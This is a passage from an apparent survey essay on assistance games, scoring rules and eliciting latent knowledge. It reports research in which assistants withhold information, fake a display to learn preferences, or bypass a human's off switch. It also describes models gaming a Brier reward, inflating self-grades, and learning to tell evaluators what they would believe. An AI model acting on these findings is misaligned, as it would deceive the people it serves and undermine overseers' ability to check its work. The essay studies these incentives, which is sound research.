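The formula has no term for questions or lessons, but both can raise the reward. Suppose ten boxes need sorting, either by date or by client, and only the manager knows which. A correctly sorted box is worth 1 and a wrongly sorted one is worth −1, so a robot that guesses earns 0 on average. If it waits while she sorts one box, it can sort the other nine correctly, and together they earn 10. The robot could also ask by holding out a box to see where she puts it.

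The human also has a reason to teach. Someone who just makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches is teaching it badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that she could explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is, and that the robot could ask what the button with the steam symbol does. They prove that demonstrating a task expertly is not, in general, the best way to teach it. In their simulated navigation task, an expert went to one of two rewarding spots and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The robot learned more from a teacher that visited both spots.

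One of their theorems shows that the human can play optimally using only the current situation, her preferences and the robot's current beliefs about those preferences, so her best next action can depend on what the robot believes. In this game she can work out its beliefs because she has seen everything it has seen. An office manager usually can't, so hearing the robot's predictions might help her decide what to teach it. That last step is an inference, because the theorem doesn't cover a human who is unsure what the robot believes.

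### What trained assistants do

In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) tested whether such behaviour emerges in practice. They trained two neural networks together, a "principal" and an "assistant", to collect objects on a small grid. Only the principal's input specified which of two kinds of object to collect. Neither network received reward until the task was over, so the assistant had to infer the target from the principal's actions.

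When each of the principal's moves carried a penalty of 0.4, the pair earned 3.6 on average, most of it collected by the assistant, while the principal alone earned 1.2. The pair earned 4.0 when the assistant knew the target from the start. Help mattered less when moves carried no penalty, with the pair earning 4.6 and the principal alone 4.0. Woodward and colleagues report that the networks learned to share information, seek it and answer questions across several versions of the game. People in the principal's place also scored significantly higher with the assistant than without it.

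The networks did all this by moving, since the researchers gave them no way to send messages, hoping that purely physical behaviour would carry over to human partners. The assistant could therefore prompt the principal for information, but it could not state which object it thought the principal wanted.

Early assistance games had few possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a much larger game in a world based on Minecraft. An assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 and each incorrect one loses 1.

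An assistant trained with PPO, a standard learning method, learned to build almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Helping would have earned more reward, so here too training failed to find behaviour that the objective favours. Laidlaw and colleagues had more success when they separated predicting the plan from acting on it. One part of their network predicts the probability of each type of block at every location, and a planner uses these probabilities to choose actions. This assistant built about 27 percent of the house and cut the simulated player's actions from 200 to 158.

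In a study, human players rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the other extra blocks.

The network has a prediction and a plausibility for every block in the house, which a player might want to see. But the assistant can only move, place blocks and break them, so it reveals a guess by building it, and the player finds out about a mistake after the block is in place. Neither this assistant nor Woodward and colleagues' could state its predictions in words. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training chatbots through assistance games and expect this would give the chatbots an incentive to ask clarifying questions, but they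 haven't tested it.

### When each side sees only part of the world

Both players in the original CIRL game see the whole situation. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) let each player see only part of it, so either may know something the other doesn't. They ask whether an assistant with exactly the right goal would ever interfere with what the human sees.

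An action is *observation-interfering* if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and earned the same immediate reward, but gave the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another, in Blackwell's sense, if the human could produce the second by adding noise to the first. Lowering a blind to keep a room cool isn't interference, because the room would have been warmer with the blind up.

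Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because interference makes the human less certain but need not give her false beliefs. If she knows the assistant's policy, she can still assign correct probabilities to what she can't see.

Sometimes the assistant has no reason to interfere. In one example, an assistant installs CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The user decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log will expose the kind of failure that an assistant trained on approval had an incentive to hide.

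If the human can infer from her own observations everything the assistant has observed, the two have an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant never takes an observation-interfering action.

### Hiding options to pass on private information

An assistant that knows something the human doesn't may interfere with what she sees in order to tell her. Suppose a user asks her computer for a list of the available versions of CUDA, some of which won't work with her other software. The assistant knows which ones, but it can only remove versions from the list. The user gets a reward of 1 if she picks a version that works and 0 otherwise.

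If four versions are available and only one works, a user choosing from the full list has a one in four chance of picking it, for an expected payoff of 0.25. If the assistant removes the three that won't work, she picks the remaining one and gets 1. Removing them is observation-interfering, because the full list would have told her more about which versions are available. Yet every optimal pair of policies in this example involves removing versions. The user doesn't need to know that the assistant is doing this, because she can treat the list as complete and pick anything on it.

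If the assistant could tell the user which version to install, it wouldn't need to hide the others. Emmons and colleagues prove that when the assistant can freely send the human everything it has observed, some optimal pair of policies contains no observation-interfering actions. They add that real messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them, so even an assistant that can write to its user may have reason to interfere.

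The shortened list can help the user more than the full one without breaking the rule that extra information never hurts a single decision-maker. That rule applies when one signal is a noisier copy of the other, and the shortened list isn't a noisier copy of the full one. Which versions are missing depends on what works with the user's software, and the full list contains no information about that. With the shortened list, the user knows less about which versions are available, but she learns what she needs to know about which ones work with her software.

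To capture this, Emmons and colleagues also define interference for whole policies. A policy interferes if, at some step, the assistant could have left a human who knows its policy better informed by behaving differently, while still having the same effect on the world and getting the same immediate reward. Removing exactly the versions that won't work is not interference in this sense, because a user who knows the policy can tell from the list which versions work.

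They prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies with no interference at this level. If an optimal assistant gives the human less information than it could, its policy can be replaced with a more informative one. The human can then add the missing noise herself and act as before, so the reward stays the same and the new pair is also optimal. The proof applies this reasoning to the policy that leaves her with the least uncertainty, since no other policy is more informative. The old rule therefore still holds for players who share a goal, because a human who receives too much information can ignore some of it.

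This standard is demanding. If the assistant knows that a door is locked, even failing to try the handle can count as interference, because a visible attempt would have shown the human that it was locked. However, the theorem guarantees only that at least one optimal pair of policies is free of interference. Other optimal pairs may involve interference, and the human may not follow her policy from the pair that doesn't.

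### Hiding the facts to learn a preference

An assistant may also interfere because it needs to learn what the human wants. Suppose a user must choose between two computers for a job. Each is built around either graphics chips or ordinary processors, made by AMD or Intel. Getting the kind she prefers for this job is worth 1 to her. Later, the assistant must choose between a graphics computer and an ordinary one for her, which is worth 10 if it picks the kind she prefers and 0 otherwise.

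Today both computers happen to be ordinary ones. If the assistant shows her this, she picks her favourite manufacturer and gets 1. Her choice reveals nothing about whether she prefers graphics computers, so the assistant has to guess later, which is worth 5 on average. The total is 6. The assistant could instead make one of the two look like a graphics computer. Her choice then reveals the preference that matters. She gets her favourite manufacturer only half the time, worth 0.5, but the assistant's later choice is worth the full 10, for a total of 10.5. (These averages assume that all her possible preferences are equally likely.)

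An assistant whose goal is to learn the user's preferences has an incentive to mislead her here, because the false display makes her reaction more informative, unlike in the example of the robot that hid a mess under the rug, where the deception made the user's reaction less informative.

The user could make the false display unnecessary by using her choice as a code, taking the first computer if she likes graphics chips and the second if she doesn't. But they would have to agree on the code beforehand, and she would have to ignore which computer she wants today. Letting the assistant send her messages isn't enough either, because a user who simply picks what she likes still sends no message back. Emmons and colleagues prove that when both can send messages freely, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference of either kind and doesn't require the human to use a code.

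In practice, the assistant could just ask her. The paper accepts that this is reasonable for a single decision, but it considers an assistant with many decisions to make, where asking each time would be a nuisance. The incentive to mislead therefore comes partly from the inconvenience of asking.

### Hiding details from a human who makes mistakes

Interference can be useful even when neither the assistant nor the human knows anything the other doesn't. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings for a command. One is worthless and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary that only identifies the better setting. If she sees only the summary, the expected value of the better setting is 4.

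A perfect decision-maker would do equally well with either. But Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when less is at stake:

Chance of choosing the better setting = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference in expected value))

A higher β means fewer mistakes. When β is 1, the user chooses correctly 98.2 percent of the time after reading the summary, so her expected reward is 4 × 0.982 = 3.93. After reading the manual, she chooses correctly 99.9 percent of the time when the better setting is worth 7, but only 73.1 percent of the time when it is worth 1. Her expected reward is therefore 0.5 × 7 × 0.999 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.731 = 3.86, so the assistant shows her the summary.

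This is the weakest of the three cases for withholding. The gain is less than 2 percent, and it reverses for someone who makes many more mistakes (with β at 0.1, the manual yields about 2.60 and the summary 2.39). The paper suggests that people are more likely to misread a long manual, but the model doesn't include reading difficulty. Its user makes more mistakes with the manual only because she sometimes learns from it that the decision hardly matters. A better reason for an assistant to withhold something is the evidence that people repeat a guess they have just seen.

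The agent's incentive to withhold disappears if the human always chooses the option with the higher expected value. Letting the players send messages doesn't remove this incentive, because neither has private information to share.

### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shopping game with five products. Each product has two qualities that vary evenly between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The user sees one quality of every product. The assistant sees the other quality of some products, and can only hide products from her. She then chooses among the rest using only the quality she can see, and how often she makes mistakes depends on β. The researchers ran 30,000 trials to estimate the average reward in each setting.

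When the assistant knew its quality for two of the five products and the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of them, which amounts to choosing for her. As she made fewer mistakes, hiding products wasted more of what she knew. The rules of the game give exact averages for the two extremes:

| Products hidden | User chooses at random | User always picks the best she can see |
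|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

The simulations also varied how much the assistant knew. When it knew nothing that the user didn't, each product it hid lowered the reward. The more it knew, the more it had to gain by hiding products. When the user makes no mistakes and the assistant knows the value of its quality for all five products, hiding two or three is best and gives a reward of about 1.42. The reward would be higher, about 1.48, if the assistant could tell her all five values and she picked the product with the highest total.

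### From observations to predictions

These results concern what the human observes about the world, so applying them to predictions of reward is an inference. In an assistance game, the human knows her own preferences. If the assistant says it expects her to rate a plan 7 out of 10, she can learn about both what it has seen and how well it understands her. The theorem about free messages suggests the assistant has a reason to share what it has seen. It gives less support for sharing what the assistant believes about her preferences. She might be able to work out those beliefs in the game, but she usually couldn't in an office.

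The incentives to withhold could also apply to an agent that shares the human's goal. Suppose the office robot has predictions about forty boxes and the manager will read only one line. It might name the three boxes it thinks she would most regret losing and leave out the rest. It might claim to expect that she wants the old invoices thrown out, just to see whether she objects. Or it might leave out its plausibilities because she makes worse decisions when she sees more numbers. In each case the robot conceals something, even though it is trying to maximise the right reward. If talking to her took none of her time, it would have no reason to do the first two.

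### The off switch when both sides have private information

In the original off-switch game, an assistant always has a reason to let a rational human decide whether its plan goes ahead. That result assumes the human knows everything the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The assistant can still act at once, switch itself off or defer to the human, and both players still receive the same payoff.

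In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
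| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the user can't tell whether it has old or new code. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she allows it, and the overall average is 1. The assistant does better by running old code without asking and deferring only when it has new code. She then knows that a request means new code, and allows it only on version 2.0. This raises the average to 1.75, the highest possible without messages. The assistant therefore bypasses her when it has old code, even though she is rational and shares its goal.

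If the assistant could tell her which code it had, it could always defer, and she would allow only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, there is an optimal pair of policies in which it always defers. Because the two share a goal, the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating, unlike a robot that benefits from a higher score than its work deserves.

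Partial improvements in the user's information can make the assistant defer to her less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always defers when the user knows only the first digit of her version. When she knows the full number, it runs one of its two types of code without asking her. The average payoff still rises, from 1 to 1.33. In another example, an assistant defers less when it has less information itself.

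More communication can also reduce deference. Allowing more possible messages never lowers the best achievable payoff, but Garber and colleagues argue that it can make the assistant defer less. In the example they print, always deferring does just as well as the less deferential policy, but raising one payoff by half breaks the tie. In the adjusted version below, the assistant knows which of three programs it has, the user knows which of four systems she has, and every combination is equally likely:

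| User's system | Program X | Program Y | Program Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With no messages, the assistant always defers and the user allows the program only on system 4, for an average payoff of 2.5. If the assistant can send one of two messages, it does best by telling her whether it has X or Y, where a mistake would greatly reduce the payoff, and running Z without asking. This raises the average to 3.29. If it deferred on Z as well, Z would have to share a message with X or Y, and the average would be 3.25. With three messages, it can name every program and always defer, for an average of 3.46. Having two messages instead of none therefore gives the user a higher average payoff but less control, and she regains that control only when the assistant can name every program.

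The human may also fail to notice that she can learn something about what the assistant has seen from its requests. Garber and colleagues show that, in that case, giving her more information about the world can lower the payoff, so an assistant that could choose what she sees might have a reason to show her less.

In all these games, the assistant bypasses the human or withholds information from her only when doing so raises the payoff they share. Garber and colleagues point out that this payoff may leave out some of what she cares about, perhaps including being asked. Their model has a single round and a rational human, and it assumes that having her decide doesn't itself lower the payoff. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

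## Rewarding an honest statement of how plausible a prediction is

Designers can reward an agent for reporting accurate predictions. When the office robot tells the manager that it is 60 percent sure she will approve of its plan, she can't check the number. But a full evaluation later shows whether she does approve, and the designers can make the robot's reward depend on how well the number fits her verdict. This works when the agent only makes forecasts, but it causes problems when the agent also chooses what happens or can influence the verdict.

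### The squared-error rule

Let the question be whether the manager will approve of a plan after a full evaluation. The robot reports a probability q, and the outcome is 1 if she approves and 0 if she doesn't. In 1950, Glenn Brier proposed grading weather forecasts by their squared error:

Penalty = (q − outcome)²

If the robot believes there is a 0.6 chance of approval and says so, its expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If it says 0.9, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. For any true belief p, the same sum comes to

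Expected penalty = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term doesn't depend on what the robot says. The second is zero only if it reports exactly what it believes.

A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster can't do better on average than by reporting its true beliefs, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The squared-error rule, or Brier score, is strictly proper. So is the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Developers use this rule to train language models to predict text. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between the reported probability q and the outcome, a robot that believed the probability was 0.6 would expect a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6 but only 0.40 for reporting 1.

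The manager doesn't have to evaluate every plan. If she evaluates one in ten, chosen at random, every expected penalty shrinks to a tenth, and an honest statement still has the lowest one. But her choice of which plans to evaluate must not depend on what the robot says. If she evaluated a plan only when the robot admitted to doubts, it could escape the penalty by never admitting any.

The rule also assumes that the robot gains nothing else from its report. If each extra 0.1 of stated plausibility makes people trust the robot more, and this adds 0.02 to its reward, then a robot that believes 0.6 does best by reporting 0.7. Boutilier (2011) studied experts who care which decision follows from their forecast, and devised scoring rules that compensate them for that stake, in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*. Designers need a good idea of the stake to use such a rule.

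### When the robot also picks the plan

A robot that chooses its own plans can lower the first term, p(1 − p), by choosing plans whose verdict is easy to predict. A plan with a 60 percent chance of approval has an expected penalty of 0.24. Throwing the manager's coat in the bin has an expected penalty of 0, because she is certain to object. A robot that minimised only the penalty would therefore throw the coat away, while honestly reporting that it expected no approval.

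In one experiment from *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, answered questions and stated its confidence, with the Brier score as its only reward. The model learned to avoid nearly all of the penalty by giving wrong answers and reporting almost no confidence in them. On one group of test questions, its accuracy was 0.0000 and its average penalty was 0.0001.

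Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, anticipated this problem and added a reward for being right:

Reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An honest model with a probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p), which is p². The expected reward is therefore 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong, 0.36 for one with a 60 percent chance of being right, and 0.81 for one with a 90 percent chance. The model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence. When the 2026 experiments combined correctness with the Brier score in this way, accuracy on the same questions was 0.63, the same as with a reward for correctness alone, but the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.36 to 0.04.

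Some proper rules cannot be added to correctness in this way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, which can make a wrong answer with near-zero confidence the better choice. With natural logarithms, an answer honestly given 60 percent confidence would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, less than the 0 for an answer that is sure to be wrong and is given zero confidence.

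### Shares in the outcome

Unlike an answer that is either right or wrong, an evening's cleaning could get any mark from 0 to 10 from the manager, and she cares how high it is. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies this more general case. A principal, such as a firm facing a strategic decision, asks an expert what to do and what will happen if the principal does it. The principal follows the advice, sees the result, and pays the expert according to the forecast and the result.

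The Brier score again gives the expert a reason to recommend an action with a predictable outcome. In one example, the best action leads to one of several equally likely outcomes, while another action is certain to lead to a bad outcome. The expert scores higher by recommending the second action.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this problem affects every rule that never makes a worse recommendation more attractive than the best one. Such a rule can strictly reward the expert for reporting the outcome's expected value, but not for reporting anything else about it, such as its variance or the probability of a particular outcome. Designers can therefore give the robot a reason to say that it expects a 6 on average, but not a reason to say whether a 6 is almost certain or the mark is equally likely to be a 2 or a 10.

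The rules that do work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Each share pays 1 for every unit of value the principal gets, and the price rises with the number of shares the expert buys. One of the simplest versions, for plans with a positive expected reward, is

Payment = r × y − r²/2

where r is the expected reward that the robot reports and y is the reward that follows. In effect, the robot buys r shares for a total of r²/2. If it recommends a plan with an expected reward of 6 and says so, it expects 36 − 18 = 18. If it claims 9 for the same plan, it expects 54 − 40.5 = 13.5. A perfectly predictable plan worth 4 would bring it only 16 − 8 = 8. The robot therefore recommends the better plan and states its value correctly.

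The reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards* is a case of the same rule. Because "correct" is either 0 or 1, that reward simplifies to twice (q × correct − q²/2). For the same reason, the expected value of "correct" is the probability of success, so the designers also learn the plausibility.

With more outcomes, they can still get close to an exact solution. One way is to set the robot's reward to the human reward minus a small weight w times the Brier penalty on a yes-or-no forecast. An honest forecaster's expected penalty is never above 0.25, so the robot would sacrifice at most 0.25w of human reward for a more predictable verdict. With w at 1, that is small compared with the cupboard's stakes of +10 and −20. The theorem rules this out as an exact solution because even a tiny penalty can change the recommendation when two plans are almost equally good. But a small weight also gives the robot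 little incentive to be honest. With w at 1, overstating 0.6 as 0.9 would reduce the robot's expected reward by only 0.09, and a robot that shares the manager's goal would accept that whenever it thought the exaggeration would lead her to a better decision.

### Predictions about plans that nobody carries out

The manager may want a forecast for every plan so that she can choose for herself, but she then sees the result of only the plan she chose. Suppose the robot believes that she would approve of clearing the cupboard with probability 0.6 and of painting it green with probability 0.1. If it reports these probabilities, she has the cupboard cleared and the robot's expected penalty is 0.24. If it reports 0.05 for clearing and 0.1 for painting, she has the cupboard painted, the expected penalty is 0.09, and nobody finds out that the forecast for clearing was false.

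Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm found in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all actions alike can fix this if the principal always takes the action that looks best. Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues instead have the principal take every action with some probability and divide the score by the probability of the action she took. If she paints the cupboard against the robot's advice one time in twenty, the penalty for the painting forecast is multiplied by twenty, so on average each forecast matters as much as if she always tested it. The drawback is that she must sometimes carry out a plan she expects to regret.

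Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, still lets the principal choose the action that looks best, but has at least two agents make forecasts and scores them against each other, so that one gains exactly what the other loses. An easily predicted action improves both agents' accuracy, so neither gains on its rival by steering the principal towards it. She judges each action by the most favourable forecast she receives for it. Hudson proves that in any equilibrium she chooses the action that is actually best. The guarantee would fail if the agents could cooperate against her.

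The problem disappears if the manager can observe the predicted fact whichever plan she chooses. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) proposes scoring a recommendation against an external outcome whether or not the principal follows it. The manager can find out whether anybody needs the papers by asking around, but she can observe her reaction to an empty cupboard only if it is emptied. Designers can therefore reward honest forecasts about the papers more easily than honest forecasts about her approval.

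### Predictions that change the verdict

People tend to repeat a guess they have just seen, so the robot's forecast can change the manager's verdict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) analyses forecasts that influence their own outcome. The paper counts a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once it has made that forecast, and calls such a forecast a fixed point.

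Imagine that the manager's verdict moves half as far as the robot's report does:

Chance of approval = 0.6 + 0.5 × (q − 0.6)

| Robot's report | Chance that she approves | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The only honest report is 0.6, but the robot does best by claiming to be certain that she will approve. That claim makes her more likely to approve and her verdict easier to predict, though by the robot's own estimate she will still refuse one time in five. If it had half as much influence over her, its best report would be 0.65, and she would approve about 61 percent of the time.

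Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule fails in some cases like this. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence outcomes, the best-scoring report is almost never honest. In 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities was 0.10. Overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven gives about that distance.

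More than one forecast may also be honest. In one example, a newspaper's AI predicts how likely a bank is to suffer a run, and readers withdraw their money partly because of what it predicts. If the AI forecast 10, 60 or 90 percent, the actual probability of a run would match the forecast. The expected Brier penalties are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so the scoring rule gives the AI a reason to choose 10 or 90 percent over 60, but no reason to prefer the forecast that makes a run unlikely to the one that makes it likely.

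For yes-or-no questions, designers who know a limit on how much a forecast can influence the outcome can choose a scoring rule that makes the best report as close to honest as they like. But the closer they want it, the more the reward for accuracy must vary from one probability to another. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to offering a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy at probabilities near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

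A better remedy is to change how the forecaster learns, so that it repeatedly fits its forecast to the latest outcomes and treats them as given. Starting from a report of 1.0 in the example above, it would see approval 80 percent of the time and report 0.8, then see 70 percent and report 0.7, and so on down to 0.6. A reward model that designers refit to past verdicts learns roughly this way. An agent that learns by trial and error which reports score best can instead settle on 1.0. Prediction markets, where people trade on what will happen, also produce nearly honest forecasts if each trader has little influence on the price. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and finds a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate.

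Sometimes any forecast would make itself false, so no honest one exists. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads the government to impose social distancing, after which cases fall. The forecaster can avoid this problem by making two forecasts, one with distancing and one without. Both can be correct as long as forecasts affect cases only through the government's decision. Ordinary scoring rules can still reward false forecasts here, for the same reason as with the green cupboard. Boeken and colleagues restore the incentive for honesty in this setting by adding a suitably scaled proper score to a reward based on how well the decision turns out.

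Conditional forecasts don't remove anchoring, though. The robot can say what it expects if the manager lets it clear the cupboard, but hearing the forecast still directly influences her opinion of the result. To avoid this, someone who hasn't heard the forecast would have to judge the result.

### A model that grades its own work

All these rules require a verdict from someone other than the agent. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tested what happens when the agent's reward is the grade it gives itself. Wireheading means interfering with the measurement of reward instead of earning the reward.

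They argue that a model earns more reward by inflating its grades than by grading honestly, regardless of the quality of its answers. The model produces an answer and a grade between 0 and 1, and it can always choose a grade of 1. If its honest grades average at most 0.8, honesty loses it an average of at least 0.2 reward per round. It can't recover this loss later, because always choosing 1 earns the highest possible reward in every round.

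Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. Training took three forms:

- In *Control*, the reward was an external score for the answer.
- In *Honest*, the model also graded itself, but the reward was still the external score.
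- In *Selfgrade*, the model's grade was the reward.

The last two used the same instructions and differed only in whether the grade affected the reward, so any difference in their results comes from that.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. Its accuracy in Control was about 0.20. The average grade exceeded average accuracy by about 0.92 on summaries but only about 0.20 on film reviews. A model can inflate its grades and still learn the task, as Mistral did on arithmetic, where it got 75 percent of the answers right.

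Separating the grade from the reward removed much of the inflation. The gap was near zero or negative on arithmetic and film reviews, but still about 0.55 on summaries. Some of that may be due to the metric, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference version and so gives a low score to a good summary that uses different words. But the Honest condition also gave the model no reason to grade itself accurately, since the reward ignored the grade. Scoring the grade against the external result with the Brier rule would give it a reason, as would having a separate judge reward the self-report. Africa and Ting also warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for instance to influence whether its developers deploy it.

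### What the evaluator can't see

Suppose the scoring works, and the robot honestly reports a 95 percent chance that the manager will approve of the cleared cupboard. It may expect her approval because nobody needed the contents, or because the cupboard had a false back and she will never learn what the robot threw away from behind it. Either way, its prediction is accurate and earns the reward. If even a full evaluation can miss something, an honest forecast of the verdict doesn't reveal what the evaluation will miss.

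In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of getting such information out of an AI system. They called it *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), where "latent" means hidden from the person asking. In their standard example, a diamond sits on a pedestal in front of a camera. A thief could steal it and tamper with the camera so that the picture looks the same. An AI system knows whether this has happened, and its developers train it to answer questions. After such a theft, a *direct translator* would report what the system knows, that the diamond is gone. A *human simulator* would report what a person would conclude from the picture, that the diamond is still there. The two give the same answer whenever the picture is accurate.

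The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest that drew 197 proposals for obtaining the direct translator and paid out $274,000. The post groups most of the proposals by the counterexample that defeats them. One proposal was to reward answers that vary with what is really happening, since the human simulator's answers depend only on the picture. But a bad reporter could use the system's hidden knowledge as a source of random numbers for choosing among stories that fit the picture. Another proposal was to reward answers that help a second AI with some task, but a bad reporter could hide information for that AI in its wording.

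### Honest and truthful answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. An answer is *truthful* if it is true and *honest* if it names what the agent considers most probable, given its beliefs and what it has observed. A football referee who relies on assistants who are right 99 percent of the time will sometimes make an honest but false call because of incomplete information. A referee who ignores perfectly reliable assistants, wrongly believing they have taken bribes, will also sometimes make an honest but false call, in this case because of the mistaken belief.

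This kind of honesty concerns only a single best guess. A robot that says "you will approve" is honest whether it considers that prediction 60 percent plausible or 98 percent, so even with a complete solution to ELK in this form, the manager wouldn't know which. Proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities, but only on the forecasts being scored. ELK requires training that leaves the agent answering honestly even when no reward depends on its answer.

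Correct feedback can make honesty and truthfulness coincide. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, if an agent observes enough to determine the answer and is capable enough, its best guesses are always right, so its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. If an agent is rewarded for true answers and the judge never makes mistakes, it maximises its expected reward by giving its honest best guess, even when it has less information.

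Real evaluators make mistakes, and some kinds of mistake reward dishonesty. If the manager marks one answer in twenty wrongly at random, the robot still does best by telling the truth. But suppose she never looks behind the false back and always marks "the cupboard is empty" as correct. A capable robot can learn this pattern and earn more by saying "empty" even when it knows there are papers behind the panel. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that reports what the evaluator would believe an *evaluation simulator*. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that does as well as possible in training is an evaluation simulator.

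### The impossibility theorem

Their main theorem applies to training without mistakes. Suppose the robot trains on 1,000 ordinary cupboards, and the manager marks every answer correctly. An honest robot earns full marks. So does an evaluation simulator, which says whatever the manager would believe, because her beliefs about these cupboards are always true. At the first cupboard with a false back, the honest robot mentions the papers behind the panel, while the evaluation simulator says that the cupboard is empty.

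The proof follows the same steps. One objective rewards true answers and the other rewards answers that match the evaluator's belief. If the evaluator is always right in training, the same behaviour is best under both, so nobody can tell from the answers and marks which objective the agent has learned to pursue. The two objectives favour different answers in any situation outside training where the evaluator would be wrong. A training method that might produce any agent with perfect training performance might therefore produce the evaluation simulator. The same reasoning applies if the robot reports probabilities and the designers grade them with the Brier score. A robot that reports how likely the manager is to believe something gets the same score in training as one that reports how likely it is to be true.

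The paper's title is stronger than this result. The theorem shows that feedback on behaviour can't make honesty certain, but it doesn't give the probability of producing the simulator, and the training could well produce an honest agent. The theorem also assumes that the training method doesn't favour any agent over others that perform equally well. Real training methods do favour some solutions, such as simpler ones. Favouring simpler solutions would help if reporting the truth were simpler than working out what an evaluator would believe, but several of the contest's counterexamples assume the opposite.

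Friedl and colleagues suggest basing feedback on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, as well as on behaviour. This might distinguish two agents that give identical answers. Designers could also put papers behind false backs themselves and grade the robot's answers against what they know is there. This teaches the robot to report on false backs, but the theorem still applies to anything the designers would miss.

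*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model with evaluators of varying quality and making its behaviour depend on which kind is judging. Users can ask the trained model to behave as if an ideal evaluator were judging. The hope is that the model will learn how verdicts change as evaluators improve, and extend that pattern beyond the best evaluator used in training. The feedback still concerns only behaviour, so the theorem allows for a model that extends the pattern correctly and for one that keeps giving the answers the best training evaluator would have accepted.

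## What language models do with their predictions about graders

The agent in the 2016 claim maximises the human reward, whereas RLHF trains a language model to maximise its score from a *grader*, the person or program that judges its answers. The grader is often a reward model or, for code, a set of automatic tests.

The model also usually can't influence when anyone evaluates its work, and it finishes its answer before a score arrives. It therefore lacks the office robot's reason to disclose its predictions.

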